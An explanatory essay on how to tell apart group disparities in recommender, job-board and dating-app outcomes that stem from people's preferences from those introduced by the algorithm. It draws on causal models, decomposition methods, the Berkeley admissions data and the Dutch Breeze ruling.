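# Telling Group Differences That Come From Preferences Apart From Those Made by an Algorithm

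## What does it mean for a group difference to come from preferences and not from the system?

Recommender systems are programs that select the few items each person sees from a very large stock, such as films, news stories, products or job ads. Ad platforms and search engines do similar work, and language models have begun to do it too. All of them often give different results to women and men, or to people of different ages or ethnic groups. Researchers call a measured difference of this kind a disparity, a term that doesn't by itself imply wrongdoing. Men may see more ads for warehouse work than women do because more men want that work, or because the program misjudges the women who want it, and the overall figure can look the same in both cases.

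A preference here is what a person would choose among options they know about and can have. A group difference comes from preferences to the extent that it would remain if the system served everyone's preferences equally well. Any difference the system adds through its data, model, objective or ranking rule is system bias. These definitions are hard to apply because platforms record clicks, searches and purchases rather than preferences, and their own earlier rankings helped shape all of those.

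Disparities draw most scrutiny when they follow a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. This is partly because of history. *Relative notions of fairness* explains that many societies have been organised around race and gender, limiting people's access to education, credit, housing and work.

### A job board with 2,000 users

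A small invented example illustrates most of the problem. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women use a job board, and one employer places a single ad there. Suppose also that an outsider knows exactly who is interested in the job, which hardly ever happens in practice.

| | Interested | Of these, see the ad | Not interested | Of these, see the ad | All who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 300 (75%) | 600 | 60 (10%) | 360 (36%) |
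| Women | 200 | 120 (60%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 160 (16%) |

The 20-percentage-point disparity comes from both preferences and the system. Twice as many men as women want the job, so the ad would reach more men even if the board treated equally interested people alike. But an interested man has a 75% chance of seeing the ad and an interested woman 60%, so a gap would appear even if as many women as men wanted the job. How to divide the 20 points between the two sources is a separate problem with more than one defensible answer.

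The size of the gap is a poor guide to its origin. A flawless board would show the ad to everyone interested and to nobody else, so it would reach 40% of men and 20% of women, which is also a gap of 20 points.

### From a person to an outcome

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes recommendation as a loop in which users produce data, a model learns from it, and users' reactions to the model's output become the next batch of data. A disparity can enter at any of these stages.

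Her interest began to form before the board existed. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) notes that women received only 18% of computer-science bachelor's degrees in 2010, and attributes women's lower numbers in such careers to social and cultural influences. If a board had launched that year, the men and women using it would have had different average interests from the first day. A difference that exists before the board can affect it counts as a difference in preferences, at least for the purpose of saying what the board did.

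The board has no direct measure of her interest, so it relies on her recorded behaviour. A click is decent evidence of interest, but a missing click is much weaker evidence of a lack of it because, as Chen and colleagues point out, she may have disliked the ad or never seen it. They call the resulting distortion exposure bias. Position also affects clicks, since people click on items near the top of a list whether or not those items suit them. So if an earlier version of the board rarely showed such ads to women, women's records now contain fewer clicks on them, regardless of what women wanted.

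Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, measured how loosely these layers fit together, using six months of logs from a news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. That is only 15 percentage points higher than the 62% match rate when each user was given somebody else's stated interests. Only 11% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's logged recommendation list. Most clicks came through headlines, category tabs and other parts of the app.

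The model then turns the records into a prediction of how likely she is to respond. This step can introduce what *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls learning bias, where a single model wrongly treats the same inputs as signs of the same outcome in every group. If interested women search with different words from interested men, and most of the training data comes from men, the model will miss many of the interested women.

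A recommender can make larger errors for one group than another even when its data are accurate, as Yao and Huang showed by simulation. They generated 400 students and 300 courses, with ratings that reflected the students' real tastes. They made women who enjoy science and engineering scarce (10% of all students, against 40% for men who enjoy it) and made some groups less likely to rate some kinds of course. A standard recommender trained on these data misjudged the tastes of women and men to different degrees. Each imbalance increased this difference, and the two together increased it most.

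Calling a group difference "natural" can be misleading. In *Causal Distillation for Alleviating Performance Heterogeneity in Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also split unequal service into two sources. They train a separate model for each group of users and call the differences in accuracy that remain between groups "natural". They attribute the extra differences that appear when one model serves everybody to the model, and try to remove only those. But the "natural" differences arise because some users leave more data than others, not because some users prefer worse recommendations. Under the definitions above, they count as system bias because they reach users through the data.

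The board then sorts jobs by predicted score and shows the top few. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, stress that this step can produce unequal exposure even when every prediction is right, because people look mostly at the top of a list. If the screen holds ten ads, and this one ranks tenth for a man and eleventh for a woman with nearly the same score, only he sees it. The ranking also depends on the board's objective, so a board paid per application will rank jobs differently from one paid per hire. When a language model does the ranking, differences can arise in other ways too. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, distinguish the model's tendency to favour certain content, its reliance on engagement counts and its direct use of an author's stated identity.

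Finally, what she sees affects what the board learns next. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a cycle of prediction, interaction and retraining in which each step influences the others. A stylised simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues illustrates how much such a cycle can enlarge a small real difference. A platform has 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups. One group is slightly more interested in the content, so its members have a 50% chance of getting a recommendation, against 40% for the other group. Users who get none leave, and newcomers resemble the users already there. Over time the less interested group shrinks to a small part of the population. The starting difference was a real preference, but the group shrank this much only because of the platform's rule combined with the way newcomers arrive.

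### Causes and diagrams

A claim about where a disparity came from is a causal claim, and the field's standard notation for such claims is the causal diagram, which draws each variable as a point and each possible direct influence as an arrow. In the job board example, arrows run from gender to interest, from interest to seeing the ad, and directly from gender to seeing the ad. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct influence, while drawing one only allows for it.

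A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, with a random term for everything outside the model. If there are no hidden common causes, the job-board table already gives these equations. A man is interested with probability 0.4 and a woman with probability 0.2. The ad appears with probability 0.75, 0.60, 0.10 or 0.05, depending on interest and gender.

Interest is a mediator in this diagram because it lies on a path from gender to the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together without either causing the other. Suppose people who live near the employer are more likely to want the job, and the board ranks nearby jobs higher. Interest and exposure would then rise together even if the board ignored interest, and an analyst who overlooked distance would mistake the effect of the distance rule for an effect of preferences.

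An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism running, rather than selecting people who already have a given value. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, did this with gender on China's four largest job boards, using identical male and female profiles that sought work in the same industry and occupation. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, required 0.9% less experience and contained slightly more stereotypically female wording, such as requests for patience. Zhang and Kuhn attribute these modest gaps mainly to the boards matching the content of ads to the gender that new workers declare, and find that workers' own actions and recruiters' reactions contributed little. Because the paired profiles differed only in gender, differences in stated preferences cannot explain the gaps. A board could argue that gender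 helps it guess what new workers want, but the size of the gaps does not show whether it guesses well.

A counterfactual concerns one person on one occasion. For example, would this woman, who did not see the ad, have seen it if she were a man? To answer, an analyst keeps the chance factors in her case the same, changes her gender and runs the equations again. The analyst can't check the answer directly, because nobody can observe the same person both ways. The analyst must also decide whether her interests should change along with her gender. This decision has large consequences, and a well-known test called counterfactual fairness is based on one particular answer.

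All this apparatus is worth the trouble because quite different mechanisms can produce the same number. In graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, the six largest departments together admitted men at a rate about 14 points higher than women. Plečko and Bareinboim represent the case with a simplified model of two kinds of department. Let λ be how much likelier men are to apply to the kind that admits more people, β the advantage of applying there, and α any direct effect of being a man on the decision. The gap then equals

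α + λβ.

The gap is 14 points both when α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, where the committees pay no attention to gender, and when α = 0.14 and λ = 0, where they favour men outright. An analyst who has only the gap cannot tell which case produced it.

### Two kinds of parity

Much of the fairness literature works with statistical tests that make no mention of causes. Demographic parity requires that outcomes have the same distribution in every group, which for the job ad means

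P(sees ad | man) = P(sees ad | woman).

The board fails, with 36% against 16%. Conditional parity requires equality only among people who share some stated characteristic *s*, such as the same interest:

P(sees ad | man, *s*) = P(sees ad | woman, *s*) for every *s*.

The board also fails this test, with rates of 75% against 60% among the interested and 10% against 5% among the rest. The flawless board described earlier would pass the conditional test but still miss demographic parity by 20 points. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) draws the same contrast for Berkeley, where one might want admission to be independent of gender either overall or within each department.

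Somebody has to choose the characteristic, and *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) explicitly leaves that choice to the user of the test. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can use this choice to game the result.

### Why the simple rules fail

Yao and Huang argue that demographic parity is suitable only when preferences are unrelated to the protected attribute. On the job board, where preferences differ by gender, raising women's exposure to 36% would mean showing the ad to 360 women. Only 200 want the job, so at least 160 of the viewers would have no interest in it. Lowering men's exposure to 16% would mean withholding the ad from at least 240 men who want the job. Demographic parity compares only each group's overall exposure, so it doesn't measure these mismatches. Some people would accept them, perhaps so that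 more women discover a kind of work they had never considered.

The opposite rule accepts any gap that tracks behaviour, so men can be shown an ad more often because they click more. Suppose the board has no outside knowledge of interest and counts users as interested only if they click on the ad. Suppose also that interested people who see the ad always click, and uninterested people never do. The log then shows 300 interested men and 120 interested women, all of whom saw the ad, so the board can report that it reached 100% of interested users of both sexes. It missed another 100 interested men and 80 interested women, but the log records them as uninterested. The board would pass this audit however many interested women it missed. The log also shows 2.5 interested men for every interested woman, when the true ratio is two to one, and a model retrained on it will start from the inflated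 figure.

### What produced the gap, and whether the cause excuses it

Each of these rules conflates two questions. The first is what caused the gap, a factual question that requires data and assumptions about causes to answer. The second is whether that cause excuses the gap, a moral and often legal question that more data will not settle.

Plečko and Bareinboim describe a spectrum of possible standards, which ranges from requiring that the protected attribute have no direct effect on the outcome to requiring that it have no effect by any path, including through people's own choices. They remark that in the Berkeley case, society may be "guilty" of creating the wrong incentives while the university itself may not be discriminating.

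The US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) had the same causal structure, with race, high-school diplomas and better-paid jobs in place of gender, departments and admission. The company's diploma requirement shut out Black workers disproportionately, even if the company never looked at anyone's race. The Court ruled against the requirement because it had this effect and the company had not shown that the jobs called for a diploma. The Court therefore expected the company to justify the same kind of mediator that many people accept as an excuse at Berkeley.

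Many people would defend some gaps that preferences don't explain, such as the one a job board creates by deliberately showing engineering jobs more often to women than to equally interested men. In the invented job board example, the counts of 400 interested men and 200 interested women are part of the factual answer, but they don't show why fewer women are interested. The women may simply like other work better, or they may have heard that this employer treats women badly, and the board's duties might well differ between the two cases.

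## Whose preferences can make an unequal outcome acceptable?

An uninterested woman who never sees the ad on the invented job board loses nothing she wants. Her own preference explains her outcome, and few people would think the board owes her the ad. But if the board shows some women's profiles to recruiters less often because recruiters tend to click on men, a woman who wants the job misses out because of the recruiters' preference. This is a third-party preference, one held by someone other than the person who bears the outcome.

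Many systems distribute recommendations and exposure at the same time. When a dating app shows Anna's profile to Ben, Ben gets a recommendation and Anna gets exposure, a chance for somebody to see her. Ben's taste is his own preference when we judge his recommendations, but a third party's preference when we judge Anna's exposure. If Ben and most other users pass over people like Anna, an app that perfectly matches every viewer's taste will leave her with few dates.

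Third-party preferences are a weaker justification for an unequal outcome than a person's own preferences. Anna would have chosen an outcome that follows her own preference, but she never agreed to Ben's, which may be a prejudice. Third-party preferences still matter, since a date takes two willing people and an employer has good reason to want an accountant who knows accounting.

### The Breeze ruling

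In 2023 the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change its matching algorithm to help users it suspected were at a disadvantage. The Institute is an independent, state-funded body that reviews possible discrimination, including at a company's own request. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the Institute's decision in detail.

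Breeze has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each of them only a handful of profiles a day. Two people who like each other's profiles arrange a date without chatting first. Breeze users can't keep rejecting suggestions until better ones turn up, as users of many other apps can, so the algorithm largely determines who gets seen.

The algorithm has no data on ethnicity and no access to photographs. Breeze doesn't ask users for their ethnicity or let them filter by it. The algorithm uses profile texts and the record of who liked whom to predict how likely two people are to match. After some users said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity, Breeze ran a check, which suggested that the app was less likely to show dark-skinned users. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius use "dark-skinned" for people with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin.

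Breeze's explanation was that people often prefer dates of their own ethnicity and that most of its users are light-skinned. Suppose an app has 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned users, and everyone likes 30% of profiles from their own group and 20% from the other. The average light-skinned profile would then appeal to 29% of all users and the average dark-skinned profile to 21%, purely because light-skinned people are the majority. The real difference could be larger. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite European research in which dark-skinned people who looked outside their own group were more likely to state a preference for light-skinned people than for others.

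Ranking can enlarge such a difference. If the app gave profiles exposure in proportion to their appeal, a dark-skinned profile would appear 72% as often as a light-skinned one. If it showed everybody only the few most popular profiles, no dark-skinned profile would appear, because in this example they all rank below the light-skinned ones. Real scores vary within groups and between viewers, so the effect would be less extreme. When a recommender shows popular items more often than their popularity warrants, researchers call it popularity bias. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it plausible that Breeze's algorithm has this bias, although Breeze did not report how strongly it favours profiles with high match scores.

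The Institute held that users are legally free to prefer dates of a particular ethnicity. But Breeze provides a service, and Dutch law forbids service providers to discriminate. The Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm doesn't use ethnicity. It did find indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantages a protected group. It therefore told Breeze that it must correct the effect.

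The Institute added that such a correction wouldn't be positive discrimination, since it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one. This matters because European courts allow preferential treatment only within tight limits. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) cites the *Kalanke* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for a woman over an equally qualified man. The paper argues that repairing a biased algorithm is often just a way to avoid discriminating, and that courts should not judge it by the standards for quotas.

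The ruling is a weaker precedent than it may seem. The Institute's decisions are advisory, and it accepted Breeze's account of the facts without a statistical test. Breeze wanted permission to change its algorithm, so it did not try to justify the existing one, and a possible defence went unexamined. Dutch law permits indirect discrimination that serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that "necessary" means that the harm is proportionate and that no less intrusive means would achieve the aim. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze might have met this test. Helping people find suitable dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, and the algorithm probably produces more matches than random suggestions would. The hard part would have been showing that Breeze had looked properly for a less harmful algorithm.

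The ruling also leaves open how far other users' preferences can excuse a gap. The Institute said that Breeze may not amplify its users' preferences, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that it is unclear whether an app may reproduce them without amplifying them. In the invented example, the question is whether 72% would be allowed. When an app spreads exposure in proportion to appeal, the remaining gap comes entirely from users' preferences and not from system bias, but those preferences don't belong to the people who lose by it. The Institute also described the discrimination as showing dark-skinned profiles comparatively less often, and on that wording 72% would fail.

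There are reasonable objections to both standards. Exposure in proportion to popularity treats popularity as a kind of merit, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this a poor fit for dating because it implies that some ethnic groups merit more than others. Equal exposure may make users wait longer for a match. It can also flag harmless differences, for instance if members of one group find partners sooner and leave the app. An auditor could allow for this by comparing only equally active users. But people may become less active because the app rarely shows them, and the adjustment would then hide part of the harm.

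Breeze also had trouble establishing the facts about its own app, because European privacy law in principle bans the processing of ethnicity data, and users who volunteer theirs may not be typical. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest tackling popularity bias directly, which requires no such data. One proposal makes all recommendations mutual, so that if Ben sees Anna, Anna also sees Ben. If the app then shows each active user a minimum number of people, each of them is also shown to a minimum number of people. This limits what the ranking adds to the effect of users' tastes, without changing those tastes. A year after the ruling, *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (Crul, 2024), a conference talk by one of the company's analysts, described efforts to audit the system within privacy law. In 2025, the Institute took a similarly broad view of what counts as a service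 when it ruled against Meta over job ads on Facebook.

### Recruiters and candidates on LinkedIn

Third-party preferences have a stronger claim to justify an unequal outcome in hiring, because employers need people who can do the work. LinkedIn's 2023 fairness framework separates equal treatment by the company's models from the broader aim of an equitable product, and does not trade one off against the other. A single standard would be awkward for LinkedIn's Talent Search, which gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates, because recruiters and candidates want different things from the list.

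Behzad, Devic and colleagues, in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, describe how LinkedIn has provided for both. For recruiters, the aim is a useful list. Each candidate's score combines an estimate of whether she is qualified with an estimate of whether she would respond. For candidates, there is a rule about representation. If a group makes up a share *p* of the candidates that the search retrieves, the number of its members among the first *k* results, *c*, must satisfy

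⌊*pk*⌋ ≤ *c* ≤ ⌈*pk*⌉ for every *k*,

where the brackets stand for rounding down and rounding up. If 40% of the retrieved candidates are women, the first 25 results contain 10 women and the first seven contain two or three.

LinkedIn's algorithm applies this rule to gender by using the scores only to order women among women and men among men. So if recruiters' prejudices had lowered all women's scores, women would lose no places to men. Even if the men in the pool really were twice as willing to respond, women would still get 40% of the places. Willingness to respond is a candidate's own preference, so the rule disregards candidates' preferences as well as recruiters' when it sets the mix of women and men. However, the rule doesn't correct for a search that fails to retrieve qualified women. In that case *p* is too low, and the recruiter will see too few women in the ranking.

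The scores still affect rankings within each gender, where an estimate of someone's own preference can harm them. If the model wrongly predicts that a woman is unlikely to respond, she drops down the list, and she can't correct the mistake because she doesn't know which recruiters failed to see her.

Behzad and colleagues tested LinkedIn's results from outside the company. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries and inferred gender from first names. Minority groups were under-represented in the early ranks on many queries, and some groups' positions changed more from day to day than others'. They also argue that some of the disparity near the top may be difficult or even impossible to remove. These findings don't show whether LinkedIn still uses the rule it described publicly in 2019. They had access only to a cheaper version of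 the product that searches part of the network, and they acknowledge that the underlying system may have changed.

### Fair treatment when people want different things

Computer scientists have proposed exact rules for cases where only people's own preferences are at stake. Their starting point is individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2012 and which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Let π(*i*) be how the system treats person *i*, usually a list of probabilities such as her chance of seeing each ad. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) measure how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, and let *D* measure how much their treatments differ. The rule is

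*D*(π(*i*), π(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) for every pair of people.

Two people who don't differ in any relevant way must therefore have identical chances.

Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, show that this can leave people worse off by their own judgment. In their example, to which names have been added here, a university assigns students to interviews with three software employers, at most one interview each. Ada, Bea and Cleo are equally qualified, while Dina has much lower grades.

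| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | X | Y | Z |
| Bea | Y | Z | X |
| Cleo | Z | X | Y |
| Dina (much lower grades) | X | Y | Z |

Under individual fairness, Ada, Bea and Cleo must all face the same lottery over the three employers. On average, at most one of them will get her first choice, because the chances of X, Y and Z can't add up to more than 100%. The university could give all three their first choices, but the rule forbids it because they would then receive different things. The rule can be especially hard on minorities, because a system that must treat similar people alike may give everyone what the majority likes.

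Envy-freeness, an older idea from the economics of fair division, relies on preferences instead. It requires that nobody would rather have someone else's treatment than their own:

π(*i*) ≽ᵢ π(*j*) for every pair of people,

where ≽ᵢ means "is at least as good, in *i*'s opinion, as". Giving Ada, Bea and Cleo their first choices passes this test. But suppose that Ada gets her interview with X and Dina gets no interview. Dina envies Ada, so the allocation fails, even though Ada's much better grades are a perfectly good reason for it. The university could comply only by treating Dina as well as Ada in Dina's own eyes, or by making Ada's treatment worse. Envy-freeness therefore asks too much wherever people want the same scarce thing and some have a better claim to it.

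Kim and colleagues' own proposal, preference-informed individual fairness, allows departures from equal treatment that the person concerned prefers. For every pair *i* and *j* there must be some alternative treatment *p* such that

*D*(*p*, π(*j*)) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) and π(*i*) ≽ᵢ *p*.

Here *p* is a treatment that individual fairness would have allowed *i* to receive, given what *j* got, and *i* likes her actual treatment at least as much as *p*. When Ada compares herself with Bea, *p* can be Bea's interview with Y, and Ada prefers X. The rule permits Dina to go without an interview because she differs so much from Ada on the relevant measure. Any system that satisfies individual fairness also satisfies the combined rule, since *p* can be *i*'s own treatment. Any envy-free system does too, since *p* can be *j*'s treatment.

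The combined rule gives sensible answers on the invented job board. Suppose all 2,000 users are equally qualified and the uninterested would rather not see the ad. A flawless board passes despite its 20-point gap, because everyone gets what they want. The actual board fails because an interested woman has a 60% chance of seeing the ad and would prefer an interested man's 75%, which is the only alternative that counts when the two are compared. Uninterested men have a smaller complaint, since they see the unwanted ad 10% of the time and uninterested women see it only 5% of the time.

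A version for whole groups works less well. Kim and colleagues also suggest relaxing demographic parity, so that women's lower exposure is acceptable if there is some way of showing the ad to women at the men's rate that no woman would prefer to her present treatment. The job board passes this test. If the ad went to the 160 women who see it now and to 200 uninterested women who don't, 360 women would see it, the same number as men. The extra 200 would rather not see it, and nothing would change for the other women, so no woman would prefer this alternative. Yet 80 interested women miss the ad, and 30 fewer interested women see it than if the board treated them like interested men. The test doesn't detect this because the alternative can reach the men's rate by adding women who don't want the ad.

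Even the individual version doesn't ensure that anyone is well served. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example in which a company chooses which of three ads to show each person. Everyone wants only the first ad, which earns the company slightly more than half a unit per person. The second earns a full unit per person from one half of the population and nothing from the other, and the third does the reverse. If the company must treat everyone identically, its most profitable choice is the ad that people want. If it only has to satisfy the preference-informed rule, it can show each half the ad that earns a full unit from them. Everyone then gets an ad that is worthless to them, but nobody envies anyone else. Kim and colleagues propose also requiring that users' overall satisfaction not fall below some minimum.

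Job ads raise a harder problem because ads compete for the same space. In another of their examples, a parent is qualified for a well-paid technology job and is also interested in children's toys. Individual fairness, applied to each ad separately, requires that she see the job ad as often as an equally qualified person without children. The preference-informed rule lets the platform show her toy ads instead if she prefers them. But a momentary preference for a toy ad is a weak reason for her never to learn about a job. If mothers tend to favour toy ads more than fathers do, the exemption would also produce a gender gap in who sees job ads. Kim and colleagues accept that some legal settings may require equal treatment even against people's preferences, and employment is an obvious candidate.

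The measure of similarity, *d*, can also reintroduce third-party preferences. On a dating app, almost everyone would like more exposure, so envy-freeness would push the app towards giving everyone about the same amount. A designer could avoid this by treating popular and unpopular users as relevantly different. But popularity reflects other users' tastes, including their ethnic preferences, and those tastes would then determine who has a right to complain. Choices of this kind may be one reason such rules have been little used in practice. Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector and found that they hardly ever use measures of individual fairness, which she considers technically and morally complex.

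Testing a working recommender for envy is also harder than comparing what it gives to different people. Zhang and Kuhn's paired profiles on Chinese job boards showed how recommendations change with declared gender, but not which list a particular woman would have preferred. To find out, a platform could show some users lists made for other people and see whether they preferred those to their own. A platform with a million users has almost a trillion possible comparisons, so it could try only a small sample and might miss envy outside it. The trials would also temporarily give some people worse recommendations. Kim and colleagues warn more generally that the exploration needed to learn people's preferences may conflict with treating them fairly.

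All of these rules assume that someone knows what people want. Kim and colleagues make this assumption, and caution that estimating preferences can introduce new bias, for example if a system estimates a minority's preferences less accurately. The job board's click log records 80 interested women as uninterested, so an auditor who relied on it would find no envy among them.

Perfect knowledge of people's present wishes wouldn't be enough either if the system had helped create them. If the job board has never shown a woman an engineering job, she may sincerely rank such jobs last and prefer her own list to any man's. Tests for envy would find none in her, or in someone with adaptive preferences, who has adjusted her wishes to her limited options.

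## Does comparing people with the same interests settle the question?

The obvious way to separate the effects of preferences from those of the algorithm is to compare people with the same preferences, which statisticians call adjustment. If equally interested men and women see a job ad equally often, any overall gap must come from a difference in interest. Adjustment works when the variable held constant really is a preference and is measured well. Most problems arise when one of these conditions isn't met.

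One form of adjustment is matching, which pairs members of one group with similar members of the other. An audit of the search engine Bing used matching, and *Counterpart Fairness* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes using it to audit machine-learning models. The method in that paper requires a measure of how far apart two people are and a threshold δ. A member of the smaller group has a "counterpart" if somebody in the other group is within δ of them. The audit compares the model's results across these pairs and leaves out everyone who has no counterpart. The result therefore doesn't apply to the people left out, who may be the ones the system treats worst.

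### Dividing the 20 points

Decomposition includes everyone in the analysis and divides the gap between groups into two parts. The composition part comes from the groups' different levels of interest, and the treatment part arises because equally interested people fare differently depending on their group. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced versions of it for studying wages in 1973.

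Let *p*(*s*) be the share of a group with interest level *s*, and *r*(*s*) the share of those people who see the ad, with M for men and W for women. Then

gap = Σₛ [*p*_M(*s*) − *p*_W(*s*)] *r*_W(*s*) + Σₛ *p*_M(*s*) [*r*_M(*s*) − *r*_W(*s*)].

The first sum is composition and the second is treatment. With many explanatory variables, economists fit a separate regression for each group. If *x̄* stands for a group's average characteristics (including a constant) and β for what each characteristic earns its members, the formula becomes

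gap = (*x̄*_M − *x̄*_W) β_W + *x̄*_M (β_M − β_W).

On the invented job board, 36% of men and 16% of women see the ad. Suppose that as many women as men became interested, while the board went on treating women as it does now. Women's figure would rise from 16% to 27%, so composition accounts for 11 points. Treating women like men would then add the other 9. But the analyst could just as well make the changes in the opposite order:

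| | Women's rate after the first change | Due to interest | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change interest first | 27% | 11 points | 9 points |
| Change treatment first | 23% | 13 points | 7 points |

The two answers differ by 2 points because being interested raises a man's chance of seeing the ad on the board by 65 points and a woman's by only 55. Multiplying that 10-point difference by the 20-point difference in how many people are interested gives the 2 points, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction depends on both differences, so it can't be attributed to either source alone. An analyst can report it separately, as 11, 7 and 2, or split it evenly to get 12 and 8, though the even split is only a convention.

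Matching also gives different results depending on which group the auditor starts with. If the auditor finds an equally interested man for every woman, using some men more than once, the average difference is 7 points. If the auditor finds an equally interested woman for every man, it is 9 points.

Which order to use depends on the question. Changing treatment first shows how many more women would see the ad if the board treated them like men, which is 7 points, or 70 women. Only 30 of those 70 would be interested in the job. The other 40 would see an unwanted ad, because the board also shows men more unwanted ads than it shows women. The treatment part is therefore a poor measure of how much women lose.

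The composition part also depends on the board, not just on people's preferences. If the board treated men as it now treats women, an 11-point gap would remain. If it treated women as it now treats men, the gap would be 13 points, and on a flawless board it would be 20. All three hypothetical boards treat equally interested men and women alike, but they differ in how closely they follow people's interests. Interpreting any of these figures as a causal effect requires further assumptions.

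### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at Berkeley, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, asked whether the admissions committees were biased. Each department made its own decisions, so they compared men with women department by department. Few departments showed a statistically significant difference, and about as many favoured women as favoured men. When they pooled the departments in a way that allowed for how hard each was to enter, they found a small but significant advantage for women. (A popular version of the story has somebody suing the university over the figures. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports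 that there was no such case.)

The six largest departments, whose figures appear in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, show how the picture can reverse:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
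| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants. About 51% of the men applied to one of them, compared with 7% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania page removes this difference by calculating admission rates as if men and women had each applied to departments in the same proportions as all 4,526 applicants combined. The rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women.

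The order problem also arises here, and it is larger than on the job board. If the departments had admitted men at the women's rates, about 52% of the men would have got in, 7 points more than actually did. If they had admitted women at the men's rates, 30% of the women would have got in, the same as the real figure. So the treatment part is either 7 points in women's favour or zero, depending on which group's rates are used. Most of the discrepancy comes from department A, where women were admitted at a much higher rate than men but only 108 women applied.

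The applicants' choice of department was probably a mixture of preference and constraint, in proportions that we can't determine from admissions records. Bickel and colleagues observed that the departments that were easier to enter tended to require more undergraduate mathematics. They thought women's earlier education and socialisation had steered them towards crowded and less well-funded fields. A woman who applied to a literature department may have sincerely wanted to study literature. But if her school had discouraged her from taking mathematics, engineering was never an option for her, and we can't tell from her application whether she would have preferred it.

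Applicants chose their departments but had no say in the admission rates. Department F turned away more than nine in ten applicants of either sex. If the university had paid for more places in the departments that women favoured, the overall gap would have been smaller with the same applications. The committees may well have been fair, as Bickel and colleagues concluded, but that doesn't mean women's preferences alone produced the gap.

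### Uber drivers' earnings

*The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that men earned about 7% more than women. Uber is a useful case because drivers set their own hours and no manager decides on their promotion. Experience on the platform, where people drove, and how fast they drove accounted for the whole gap. Cook and colleagues also tested customer discrimination, a preference for particular hours, and any extra reward for working intensively within a week, and found that none of these affected men and women differently.

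A decomposition that explains the whole earnings gap is unusual. It is good evidence that Uber did not pay women less for the same driving, but weaker evidence that women chose to earn less.

Drivers learn on the job, so those who have spent more time on the road earn more. Cook and colleagues suggest that women value time away from paid work relatively more than men do. This may be a preference, but a mother who has to stop driving when school ends is also constrained.

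Drivers' choice of where to work also mixes preference with constraint. It depended largely on where they live and, to a lesser extent, on safety. A woman who avoids a profitable district at night because she fears an assault does prefer safety to the money, but many men wouldn't face the same trade-off. The 2018 working paper attributed this part of the gap to "preferences" over where to work, and the published version changed the phrase to "preferences and constraints" but kept the same numbers in the abstract.

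Speed comes closest to a plain preference, but how much more a faster driver earns depends on how the company pays for trips. A formula that rewarded speed less would reduce the pay gap without changing anyone's driving, much as extra places in popular departments would have reduced the admissions gap at Berkeley.

### Adjusting for too much or too little

In both studies, the explaining variable may have been shaped by past unfairness. The problem is worse when the variable is the means by which the unfair treatment happens. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, based on the *Griggs* case. Suppose an analyst tests whether the Duke Power Company was less likely to hire Black applicants, and controls for whether each applicant had a high-school diploma. The racial gap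 in hiring would probably shrink. But the diploma requirement was the practice being challenged, and controlling for diplomas removes its effect from the estimate.

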